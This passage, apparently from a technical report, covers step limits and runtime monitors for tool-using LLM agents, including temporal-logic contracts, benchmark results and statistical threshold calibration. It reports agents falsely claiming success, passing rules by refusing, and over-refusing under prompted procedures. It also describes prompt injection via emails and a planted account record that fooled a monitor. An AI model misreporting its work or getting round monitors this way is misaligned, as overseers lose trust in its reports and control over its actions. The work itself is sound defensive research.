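None of ContrAgent's published predicates counts steps as model turns. ContrAgent gives each tool call its own position in the trace, so an agent that reads two files in one turn moves forward by two. A developer would have to add a counter that rises once per turn, which ContrAgent's definition of a counter allows. AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, comes closer to supporting this because its record of totals includes the number of steps, and developers can write predicates that read that record. Agent-C's predicates cover the order of calls and their arguments, and none of them counts, so a step limit in Agent-C would need a tool whose state contains the count.

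### A relative step limit with a duty

The limit should depend on the kind of task. Before the run starts, the software classifies the task and looks up N in a table, which might give 3 for a question about a folder and 40 for a bug fix. (These values are invented; the next section covers how to estimate them.) N then stays fixed for the whole run. The agent should not be able to influence the classification, since it could otherwise raise its own limit by relabelling the task.

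Let n be the number of steps so far, including the current one, and let "report" be true at a step where the agent calls a tool that explains the delay to the owner. H is a hard limit well above N. The contract has three clauses:

- Limit: G(n ≤ N)
- Duty: G(n = N + 1 → F report)
- Cap: G(n ≤ H)

The formula G(n > N → F report) is stricter than the rule it seems to express, "a late run must eventually report". A step count never falls, so the trigger n > N is still true at the last step of a late run, and the formula requires a report at that step, however many the agent has already sent. A normal run ends with a message without tool calls, so every late run that ended normally would fail, even though the monitor applied the formula correctly. *SoK* warns that when a system translates English into logic automatically, the guarantee covers the formula and not the sentence it came from. ContrAgent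 can have a language model draft its formulas, and it translates each one back into English for a person to review.

With the trigger n = N + 1, the duty arises only once. Here is a run of six steps on a question about a folder, with N = 3 and H = 9:

| Step | What the agent does | Limit | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lists the folder | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| 2 | reads a file | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
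| 3 | reads a second file | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| 4 | searches the folder | permanently violated | currently violated |
| 5 | reports the delay | permanently violated | currently satisfied |
| 6 | answers the question | permanently violated | currently satisfied |
| End | | violated | satisfied |

The cap's verdict is "currently satisfied" throughout the run and "satisfied" at the end. The final record shows that the run was late and that it did what the contract requires of late runs. Joining the three clauses with ∧ would lose this information, because the combined formula would be permanently violated from step 4, whether or not the agent reported.

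After step 5, the duty is permanently satisfied, since n can never be 4 again. The monitor still returns "currently satisfied", because the automaton's input includes only whether n = N + 1 is true, not the fact that the count cannot go down, but this is harmless here.

The limit clause would not work as a soft limit in ContrAgent's online mode. By default, ContrAgent blocks the first call that permanently violates a guarantee and removes it from the trace. The fourth step's call would fail and the count would return to 3, so every later tool call would fail too. A developer could load only the duty and the cap online and check the limit offline. AgentLTL solves the problem more directly by giving each rule a severity level. At the lowest level, "tolerate", the software logs a warning and the run continues.

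Removing blocked calls from the trace also causes a problem for step limits. An agent that keeps proposing the same forbidden call uses a model turn each time, but the count of permitted calls stays the same. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes attempts from completed effects, since a blocked request changes nothing in the outside world but still belongs in the record. A step limit should count attempts, because blocked calls use model turns just as permitted calls do.

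### When online and offline checks agree

The limit and the cap are safety properties, meaning that any violation becomes permanent at some step in the trace. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo prove that the online and offline checks agree for safety properties if the trace meets the contract's assumptions about the agent's environment. If the finished trace breaks the rule, an exact online check fails at the step where the violation became permanent. Conversely, if the online check fails at some step, nothing later can repair the violation, so the offline check fails too.

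ContrAgent's online alarm may come late. It reports a violation only when rewriting simplifies the remainder of the formula to "false", which does not always happen as soon as the remainder becomes contradictory.

The online check never fails on this duty, because the agent could always still report at the next step, so the duty is not a safety property. If the agent had skipped its report and answered at step 5, only the check at the end would have found the breach. AgentLTL leaves such rules to the offline check. ContrAgent reminds the agent of its pending duties when the session is about to end, and records a failure only if the agent still does not fulfil them. Agent-C ends the run with an error and returns no answer, which is too harsh for a soft limit, because the user would lose a correct answer over a missing explanation.

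An author can avoid the disagreement by giving the duty a deadline. Let m be the number of reports the agent has sent since step N. The clause

G(n ≤ N + 2 ∨ m ≥ 1)

means that a run may not reach step N + 3 without a report. This is a safety property, so both checks give the same result. It is also more lenient towards small overruns. In the example, a run that answered the question at step 4 or 5 would owe no report, whereas under the original duty it would have failed. This version is better for most purposes.

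### What plain temporal logic cannot express

LTLf describes the order of events but not the time between them, as *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains. A limit such as "the agent must report within ten minutes" needs metric temporal logic, which adds time bounds to the temporal operators. ContrAgent's software has a predicate for the time since an event, but its formal model does not include time.

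Rates over a moving window, such as "at most 15 of the last 20 tool calls may be searches", are harder. *SoK* points out that Boolean temporal logic cannot add up numbers, and names three alternatives: a finite encoding, metric first-order logic with aggregation, or a language for computing with streams of data. The finite encoding is possible but clumsy, because an automaton that remembers which of the last 20 calls were searches has 2²⁰ states, about a million.

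MonPoly, a monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, can express such rules directly. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Kekatos and colleagues, gives an example for an agent that operates physical devices. The rule forbids a third operation of the same device within six hours:

(c ← CNT s; d (ONCE[0,6] actuate(d, s))) ∧ c ≥ 3

ONCE[0,6] means "at some time in the last six hours", and CNT counts the operations s separately for each device d. The formula describes a violation, so MonPoly raises an alarm when it becomes true. On a test log with operations at hours 0, 2, 5, 30, 33 and 40, MonPoly raised one alarm, at hour 5. An engineer who already uses ContrAgent could instead add a counter for the window and give the automaton only the result of comparing the counter with its bound, as with the step count.

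A quota such as "at most 10 of every 200 runs may go past step 40" concerns many runs, so no formula about a single trace can express it. The monitor has to keep a count across runs. The logic also doesn't define its atoms. A rule against eight steps in a row "without new information" is easy to write as a formula, but somebody must first decide how a program recognises new information.

### How the checkers performed

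Tests of these tools mostly cover hard procedural rules, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an order, and none covers a step limit that depends on the task. The closest is a demonstration in which ContrAgent caught a third transfer in a short trace that its authors had constructed. Two of them, Xiao and Liu, belong to Sponsio Labs, which develops a tool of this kind, and ContrAgent's code derives from the company's software.

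The main live test ran an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, each with a written operating procedure. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that were refused or blocked.

| Safeguard | Success | Safety | Median time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
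| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The unguarded agent had not seen the procedure, so its low safety score is no surprise. The agent with the procedure in its prompt is a fairer comparison, and ContrAgent beat it on both measures. The gap grew with the number of rules. The prompted agent completed 87% of what the procedure permitted on tasks with one or two rules, but only 18% on tasks with ten or more, because it refused too much. ContrAgent's success rate never fell below 77%.

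The same rules did less well on recorded runs. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo replayed SOPBench traces from 23 models, and ContrAgent caught about 75% of the unsafe ones. It caught only 55% of the 95 unsafe traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 98% in the live test may be partly due to the choice of tasks. It raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of safe traces for 19 of the 23 models. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo attribute the misses to rules that the contracts did not cover, because correcting the most influential atom by hand raised the catch rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

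A further test applied ContrAgent to 4,464 finished traces from τ²-bench, where a run counts as a success if the database is correct at the end. Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four of its attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When success also required following every procedural rule, the figure was 0% in all three domains. Most of this drop came from one policy rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. At least 97% of Claude's successful runs broke it. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. A score that allows no breaches can thus depend almost entirely on one minor rule, which is a good reason to report the verdict on each rule separately.

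Elkoussy and Perez tested AgentLTL on artificial tasks in which seven models had to follow a set procedure using simple arithmetic tools. They scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. In the offline check, the models' average scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. The models passed 86% to 98% of the rules about the number of calls, but only 11% to 69% of the rules about the overall order. A model could get the right answer without following the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the order rules.

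Elkoussy and Perez then checked the rules while the agents were running, in two ways. In the milder one, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it. This raised the average scores of five models, one of them from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered those of the other two. The stricter version ended the run after three violations of the same rule. It gave three of the models their lowest score of any setting (four according to the paper's text, but three in its table), because an agent can't recover from its mistakes once the run has ended.

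In some runs, the agent satisfied a rule without doing the task. In another AgentLTL experiment, every name in an answer had to appear in some tool result. When the prompt emphasized this rule, more answers from the larger models passed, but most of the added passes were refusals, which contain no names to check. A step limit has the same weakness, since an agent that gives up at step 1 satisfies it. The monitor's verdict is therefore useful only alongside a check of the agent's result.

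### What a trace must record

Kekatos and colleagues explain why a good logic may still produce poor verdicts. They ran MonPoly on recorded traces from two collections of attacks on agents. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. In STAC, a series of harmless-looking tool calls produces a harmful result. The study's five general rules all require approval before a risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. The monitor flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs.

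The false alarms occurred mostly because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The rule "a payment requires an earlier approval" therefore flagged every payment, and a list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts. Narrowing the rule for bank transfers to flag only payments to recipients who did not appear in earlier account data reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection from 79% to 70%.

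ContrAgent did much better on AgentDojo, where it reduced the share of successful attacks across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked only 0.8% of harmless runs. But its list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a monitor in ordinary use would not have.

The information in a trace must also be trustworthy. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged banking run, formatted like an account record and naming the attacker. The monitor then accepted the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of cases. They fixed this by having the monitor accept only values returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, which stopped all of the planted lines without reducing detection. A contract that lets an owner extend a run needs similar protection, or a web page containing the words "20 more steps granted" could raise the limit.

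Ferrando gives a general test for whether a trace contains enough information to check a rule. If two runs have identical traces but should get different verdicts under the rule, no monitor can judge both correctly. In one of his experiments, an agent got approval to send a report about incident A and then tried to send one about incident B. The monitor blocked the second report when the trace included the incident's identifier, and let it through when the identifier was missing. Filtering the trace is also risky, because if the software leaves out read-only calls to save space, a long run will look short under a rule that counts events.

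For a soft step limit with a duty, and for the related limits on tokens, time and repetition, a trace needs the following:

| Field | What the monitor uses it for |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | keeping a separate count for each run |
| Task type, set before the run | looking up N |
| Step number | counting parallel calls in one turn as one step |
| Tool name and arguments | recognising reports and repeated calls |
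| Outcome of each call (completed, failed or blocked) | counting attempts without mistaking them for effects |
| Time | time limits and moving windows |
| Tokens used | token limits |
| Source of each approval | accepting extensions only from the owner |
| End of the run and its cause | making verdicts final, and telling a finished run from one that a cap cut off |

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields, including the time, the tool, a session identifier, an identifier for each approval and the system's state before and after each action. Their list is meant for security rules and has no task type, step number, token count or end marker. None of the three attack collections they examined records real times.

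Extra fields do not help if the event they describe can't happen. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything after that. In τ-bench, users send about seven messages per run, and 52.5% of the recorded runs contain an approval before the agent changes any data. Likewise, a contract that requires a late agent to ask permission to continue works only if someone is available to answer during the run.

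## What counts as a typical length

The relative step limit takes its N from a table, which gave 40 for a bug fix. In practice, that number has to come from past runs. An engineer picks a set of reference runs and computes F(n), the share of them that took at most n steps. A typical length is a summary of F, such as the median, and N is that length or a multiple of it. The limit therefore depends on which runs and which summary the engineer chooses.

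Take 19 successful bug-fixing runs by one agent (the data are invented), with these lengths in steps:

9, 11, 12, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24, 27, 31, 36, 44, 58, 95

The median is 20. The mean is about 26.5, longer than 13 of the 19 runs, because a few long runs pull it up.

### Median, mean or percentile

Here are five ways to turn "much longer than usual" into a number. The 75th percentile is the shortest length that at least 75% of the runs did not exceed, and the 90th percentile is defined the same way, using 90%.

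| Rule for N | N | Successful runs longer than N |
|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 31 | 4 |
| Twice the median | 40 | 3 |
| Twice the mean | 53 | 2 |
| 90th percentile | 58 | 1 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 68 | 1 |

The 40 steps used so far are thus twice the median, a rule that would flag 3 of these 19 good runs.

A single extreme run can distort the rules that use the mean. If the longest run had taken 950 steps instead of 95, the median would still be 20, but the mean would be 71. The standard deviation is even more sensitive, so one extreme run can raise N enough to let another pass. Without the 95-step run, the last rule gives N = 48 and flags the run of 58 steps, but including it raises N to 68, so the 58-step run passes.

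Setting the limit at a percentile fixes the share of reference runs that exceed it, but future runs may exceed it more or less often. If the limit is a multiple of the median, the share depends on how spread out the lengths are, which varies between models. Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, ran one coding agent with three models and no turn limit on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects.

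| Model | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44 | 52 | 64 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 28.5 | 44.5 | 39 |
| GPT 4.1 | 39 | 49.5 | 66 | 56 |

A limit of 1.5 times the median would be 78 turns for Claude, and at most a quarter of its runs were longer than that. For Gemini, the limit would be 43 turns, and at least a quarter of its runs were longer.

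A percentile is the better choice when there are many runs, but a multiple of the median is safer for small samples. With only 19 runs, the 90th percentile is the length of the second-longest run, so if that run had taken 46 steps, N would be 46.

### Which tasks, which model, which harness

Suppose the log also contains 19 questions about a folder, each answered in two steps. If the engineer pools them with the bug fixes, the median falls to 5.5 steps. A limit of twice the median would then be 11 steps, and 17 of the 19 bug fixes would exceed it. Real logs contain such mixtures. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent operating a desktop computer on 361 tasks, some of them impossible. When the agent correctly refused an impossible task, the run took one step. Feasible tasks took 20 steps on average.

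Narrower groups fit each task better but contain fewer runs. The grouping must also rely on facts known before the run starts. "Bugs that needed changes to five files" would predict length well, but nobody knows which bugs belong in that group until the agent has finished.

In Gao and Peng's data, changing only the model moved the median from 28.5 turns to 52. The harness, the software around the model, also affects run length. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) reports averages from 18 to 44 turns per run on the same coding tasks, depending on the combination of model and harness, and the best scores came from neither the shortest nor the longest runs. In *EET* (2026), which tests a method for ending unpromising runs early, one harness made 7,250 calls to GPT-5-mini and another made 58,607.

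Run lengths differ between harnesses partly because some produce more turns in which the model takes no action. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found an average of about two such turns per task in the OpenCode harness and 0.2 to 0.3 in Goose. A team that moved from Goose to OpenCode would therefore see its runs grow by nearly two steps from these turns alone.

### All runs or only successful ones

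Gao and Peng computed their percentiles over all runs, including failures. They found that 12 of the 75 tasks Claude solved had needed more turns than the 75th-percentile limit, as had 9 of 63 for Gemini and 8 of 62 for GPT 4.1. The limit was thus roughly the 84th to 87th percentile of the successful runs.

A hard cap would still lose a lot of good work. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) applied the same rule to recorded runs of a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. The rule saved 13% to 21% of the cost, but the share of tasks solved fell by 8 to 16 percentage points, similar to the drop of 8 to 12 points in Gao and Peng's recorded runs. Gao and Peng still recommend the 75th percentile because the share fell less in their live tests, where the agents saw a countdown.

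For a soft limit, the reference set should contain only successful runs. An agent that often gets stuck has many long failures, and including them would treat getting stuck as typical.

Someone then has to check which runs succeeded, because the agent's own claims are not reliable enough. In Kumar and colleagues' study, 64 of the 331 runs that the agent claimed as successes had failed. The failed runs also tended to be longer, with a median of 23 steps against 10 for solved tasks, so choosing the reference set by the agent's claims would make the limit too high.

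### Runs that a cap cut short

Many reference runs come from software that already had a cap. A run that the cap ended is censored, meaning we know only that its natural length is greater than the cap. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models compete by improving code, allows 30 turns per round, and some models often use all of them. For those models, the average length would mostly reflect the cap.

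Suppose ten of the 19 runs had an old cap of 15 steps, and the other nine had no cap. Three of the ten finished in time, at steps 9, 12 and 15. The cap stopped the other seven, which would otherwise have succeeded after 16, 18, 21, 24, 31, 44 and 95 steps. The log then contains 12 complete lengths and seven entries that mean "more than 15".

The two obvious ways to handle the seven runs both set the limit too low, at 32 or 30 steps instead of 40. Leaving them out gives a median of 16 and a limit of 32, while counting them as 15-step runs gives a median of 15 and a limit of 30.

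A survival curve shows the share of runs still going after each step, and it counts each censored run up to the step where it was cut off. At each step where a run finishes, the engineer multiplies the current share by the fraction of the remaining runs that do not finish at that step. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier method.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Runs that finished at it | Share still going afterwards |
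|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 18 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 17 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 14 | 15 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 14 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 17 | 6 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 23 | 4 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 27 | 3 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 36 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 58 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After step 15, the seven censored runs drop out and six remain. One of these finishes at step 17, so the share falls by a sixth, from 0.68 to 0.57. It first drops below one half at step 20, so the estimated median is 20. This matches the true median exactly, but only by luck. If the cap had applied to the other nine runs instead, the estimate would have been 18.

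The method assumes that the reason a run was cut short is unrelated to how long it would have lasted. This holds for a cap that applied to every run before a certain date, but not when a user stops a run out of impatience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted the reasons people interrupt Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that in 17% of cases the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Those runs would probably have lasted longer than average, so treating them as ordinary censored runs makes the estimate too low.

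The example also assumes that all seven censored runs would have succeeded, which the engineer can't know from a real log. If none would have succeeded, the median length of the successful runs is 16, so the engineer can only say that the median probably lies between 16 and 20.

If every run has the same cap, the curve stops at the cap. With a cap of 30 on all 19 runs, 14 would finish and five would be censored. The median would still be 20, but the engineer would know only that the 90th percentile is above 30 and could not compute the mean. Runs still in progress at the time of the calculation are censored too. Ignoring them biases the result downward, because short runs finish first.

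### Measured lengths

Majgaonkar and colleagues give the average lengths of successful and failed runs for three coding agents. They count every thought, action and result separately, so dividing their lengths by three gives a rough number of model turns. SWE-bench Lite is another selection of tasks from the same benchmark family.

| Agent | Benchmark | Successful runs | Average length | Failed runs | Average length |
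|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Lite | 124 | 61 | 173 | 80 |
| OpenHands | Verified | 265 | 54 | 228 | 99 |
| SWE-agent | Lite | 170 | 158 | 129 | 178 |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 333 | 152 | 167 | 180 |
| Prometheus | Lite | 75 | 87 | 200 | 136 |
| Prometheus | Verified | 191 | 147 | 155 | 221 |

For OpenHands on Verified, the average length is 75 over all runs but 54 over successful ones. The lengths are as lopsided as in the invented data. Successful runs ranged from 18 to 295, with a standard deviation of 40, so one standard deviation below their average is 14, which is less than the length of the shortest successful run.

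Bouzenia and Pradel examined 40 runs from each of three agents, and about ten of each agent's runs succeeded. RepairAgent averaged 22 iterations when it succeeded and 40 when it failed. Its cap was 40, so most of the failed runs must have been cut off, and how long they would otherwise have run is unknown. OpenHands had a cap of 100 iterations, which some failed runs reached. AutoCodeRover averaged only six iterations because it searches for the fault, writes a fix and stops without testing it.

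The cap of 100 iterations probably also explains why the longest OpenHands runs in Majgaonkar and colleagues' data have 295 to 297 events, just under three times 100, whether they succeeded or failed. Some of the successful runs may have reached the cap with a working fix already in place. This did happen in Kumar and colleagues' study, which also ran a much weaker agent on its 361 tasks. That agent reached the cap of 100 steps in 147 runs, 15 of which were correct. Because the cap censored 41% of the runs, no percentile of run length above the 59th can be computed for this agent.

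The best published figures from outside benchmarks are in minutes. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The company calls this a turn, but it is closer to a whole run than to a step. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was over 45 minutes in early January 2026, about 60 times the median. That range covers everything from small edits to large projects, so a limit of twice the overall median would be useless for most of them.

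### Why baselines age

In Anthropic's figures, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, possibly because the number of users doubled within a few weeks. An engineer who tracks only the median would miss changes like these, so the percentile that sets the limit is the one to recheck.

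One cause of such changes is that models can do bigger tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks a "time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. Users who notice will give their agents harder work, so last year's runs will no longer show what length is typical, even for tasks with the same label, such as "bug fix".

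These hours measure human work, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours does not run for 27 hours, and there is no fixed rate for converting human hours into agent steps. Difficulty also rises unevenly with human time. Fithian found that tasks taking a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as those taking 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with time. The human times are also subject to selection bias, because METR averages only successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) reports in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

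But a better model may also need fewer steps for the same task, so the net effect on run length is hard to predict, and each new model needs new reference runs. When Kumar and colleagues replaced their agent's planning model with a stronger one but kept the old alarm threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. Their alarm uses several signals besides length, but a step limit has the same weakness. Smaller changes may be harmless. *Done, But Still Working* tested an instruction to keep the model's reasoning to two short sentences, and the average number of steps barely changed (49.8 against 50.6).

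Computing N from only the most recent runs keeps it current, but also lets it adapt to an agent that is getting worse. If runs become 10% longer every month, they will be about three times as long after a year, though no month will look unusual next to the one before. Comparison with an old set of reference runs can reveal this drift, so it is worth keeping one, along with the model and harness versions that produced it.

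### Long for the task, or long from here

A run can be long compared with similar runs without being further from the end than it was at the start. Suppose an agent alternates between editing a file and running the tests, and each test passes with probability 0.25. Let E be the expected number of steps. Each round takes two steps, and with probability 0.75 the agent is then back where it began, so

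E = 2 + 0.75E,

which gives E = 8. A run exceeds 16 steps only if the first eight tests fail, which has probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%. A run that has just failed its eighth test is therefore unusually long for this kind of task. Yet its next test is as likely to pass as its first was, and it still expects 8 more steps.

This is a Markov model, in which the future depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. In this example, an agent that has just made an edit has an expected 7 steps left instead of 8, because it can go straight to running the tests.

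In practice, the forecast often changes as a run gets longer, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the bugs have a pass probability of 0.5 per test and the other half 0.1. At the start, the expected length is 12 steps. After eight failed tests, the bug is almost certainly a hard one, and the expected remaining length is about 20 steps. The invented runs fall between these two cases. The three that went past step 40 took another 4, 18 and 55 steps. Their average of about 26 is roughly the expected length at the start.

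Some monitors learn such models from traces. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes one that assigns each step to a state, such as "collect information" or "try to fix the bug", and keeps updating the probabilities of moving between states. For RepairAgent, the learned model might show that after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar calls 25% of the time. A program called a model checker then computes the probability of success and the expected number of cycles to completion. A very high number of cycles suggests a loop. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani doesn't report how accurate its forecasts are. Its expected number of cycles is also a minimum, calculated as if the agent always made the choices that lead to the quickest finish, so an agent that keeps choosing badly may look closer to the end than it is.

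*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model to predict safety instead of length. It estimates the probability that a run will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. If a transition is possible but never occurs in the traces, a simple count gives it probability zero, so *ProbGuard* adds a small constant to the count of every valid transition. This would also be useful for predicting length.

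Both systems depend on how people define the states. Suppose the agent in the edit-and-test example starts repeating the same wrong edit. Its chance of passing is now zero, but a model whose only states are "edit" and "test" will keep predicting 8 more steps. To avoid this error, the state would have to include whether the edit is new.

### A task with no reference runs

If a user asks the bug-fixing agent to move a database to a new system, which it has never done before, the table will have no N for that task.

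The engineer could borrow a limit from a related task. *EET*, for example, includes a comparison method whose turn limits are percentiles from runs on SWE-bench Lite. Borrowing between Lite and SWE-bench Verified would work well for OpenHands, whose successful runs averaged 61 events on Lite and 54 on Verified. It would work less well for Prometheus, which averaged 87 and 147, though its model also changed between the two. An engineer with only the Lite runs could not have predicted this difference.

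A few trial runs give only a rough estimate of typical length. If the engineer set N to twice the length of just one of the 19 bug-fixing runs, N could be anything from 18 to 190. With three runs chosen at random, the median lies between 15 and 27 about 69% of the time, so N would usually fall between 30 and 54. That estimate is good enough for a limit that only triggers a short report, but not for one that ends the run.

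Until there are more runs, it is better to leave N blank and rely on rules that don't need a typical length, such as a hard limit and the rule against eight steps in a row without progress. The hard limit should be well above any plausible run length, because a tight one would cut runs short and hide the full lengths the engineer needs to estimate N.

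## Setting the threshold from past runs

A percentile fixes the share of past runs that exceed a limit, but future runs may exceed it more or less often. The people who answer the alarms need a limit that keeps the false-alarm rate, the share of future successful runs that set off the alarm, at or below a stated level α. The engineer can calibrate such a limit from successful reference runs alone.

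### The conformal rule

The simplest method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that makes few assumptions about the data. The engineer sorts the lengths of the n successful reference runs and takes the one ranked at (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. That length is the limit N, and the alarm goes off when a run goes past it. The 19 bug-fixing runs give these limits:

| Allowed false-alarm rate α | 20 × (1 − α) | Rank | Limit |
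|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 18 | 58 steps |
| 0.05 | 19 | 19 | 95 steps |
| 0.01 | 19.8 | 20 | none |

This works because the next successful run, if it is of the same kind as the other 19, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the lengths are ordered from shortest to longest. It exceeds the 18th of the old lengths only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has probability 2/20, or 0.10. For n runs and rank k, the probability is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), and the rule uses the smallest k that keeps it at or below α. If several runs tie, the true rate can only be lower.

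For α = 0.01, the rule sets the limit at the 20th of 19 lengths, which does not exist. Even a limit equal to the longest run leaves a 1 in 20 chance that the next run is longer. An engineer who used the ordinary 99th percentile of these runs, 95 steps, would expect one false alarm in a hundred but could get one in twenty. A conformal limit for α = 0.01 needs at least 99 runs.

The rule can include censored runs by counting each as longer than every complete run. This can only raise the limit, so the false-alarm rate stays within α. But with a 30-step cap on all 19 runs, rank 18 falls among the five censored runs. The highest limit the rule can then give is 27 steps, the 14th length, and its false-alarm rate may be as high as 30%.

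### What the rate averages over

The argument requires the 20 runs to be exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled, their lengths would give no clue about which one was new. The lengths may follow any distribution. The steps within a run may also depend on each other, because the rule uses only one number per run, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes for a similar alarm on a two-armed robot. Exchangeability fails if the new run comes from a harder kind of task or a different model.

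The promised rate is an average over tasks. If half the runs are easy and never exceed the limit, a rate of 5% overall means 10% on the other half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested alarms for agents that might obey instructions planted by an attacker. One alarm had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging program Slack. An engineer who wants the rate to hold for each type of task has to calibrate the threshold separately for each type.

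The rate is also an average over all the sets of reference runs the engineer might have collected. Any one set may be unlucky. The 58-step limit has a true false-alarm rate above 10% if no more than one of the 19 runs was longer than the true 90th percentile. The probability of that is

0.9¹⁹ + 19 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁸ = 0.42.

So an engineer who follows the rule correctly still has a 42% chance of setting a limit that raises too many false alarms. There is an 8% chance that the true rate of false alarms is above 20%.

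### Learn-then-Test

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this control "in expectation" with control "with high probability", which bounds the rate for all but a small share δ of the possible reference sets. Learn-then-Test, the procedure from *Learn then Test* (2021), is one way to get this stronger guarantee.

Before looking at the data, the engineer lists candidate limits from the most lenient down, such as 200 steps, 199, 198 and so on. For each candidate in turn, the engineer assumes that it is too low, meaning that more than α of successful runs would exceed it, and tries to refute this. If x of the n reference runs exceed the candidate, the relevant figure is the probability that x or fewer would do so if the true rate were exactly α:

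p = Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

If p is at most δ, usually 0.05, the candidate passes and the engineer tries the next one. The engineer stops at the first failure and uses the last candidate that passed as the limit. With 95% confidence, that limit's false-alarm rate is at most α.

Running many tests normally increases the chance that at least one gives a wrong answer. The fixed order avoids this problem because the procedure can end on a bad limit only if the first candidate in the list that is too low passes its test, which has probability at most δ. A common alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With 50 candidates, each test would have to reach 0.001, and the engineer would need at least 66 reference runs to certify a rate of 10%, compared with 29 with the fixed order.

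The extra confidence makes the limit higher, because fewer reference runs may exceed it. For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Successful reference runs | Runs allowed past the limit, conformal rule | Runs allowed past the limit, Learn-then-Test |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | no limit passes |
| 100 | 9 | 4 |
| 290 | 28 | 20 |

The last row uses the sample size from the study by Kumar and colleagues, whose desktop agent succeeded on 290 tasks. They used Learn-then-Test to calibrate an alarm on the number of steps, where a step is one mouse or keyboard action. The alarm fires at 74 steps for a rate of 5%, at 40 for 10% and at 26 for 20%. The 40-step alarm fired on 6.9% of the successful runs, which matches 20 out of 290.

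A plain length limit can be set with a shortcut from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), which computes directly which rank gives the required confidence. With 100 runs and the same α and δ, it is the 96th, which leaves four runs above the limit, as in the table.

The conformal rule is good enough for a limit that only triggers a short report, since a few extra reports do little harm. A limit that pauses or ends runs should be set with the higher confidence.

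### The smallest sample that can certify a rate

Learn-then-Test gives no limit for the 19 runs, however lenient the first candidate. Even if no run exceeds it, p is 0.9¹⁹, or 0.135, which is above 0.05. In this best case, with no false alarms in the reference set, the condition for passing is (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

| False-alarm rate | Runs needed for the conformal rule | Runs needed for 95% confidence |
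|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

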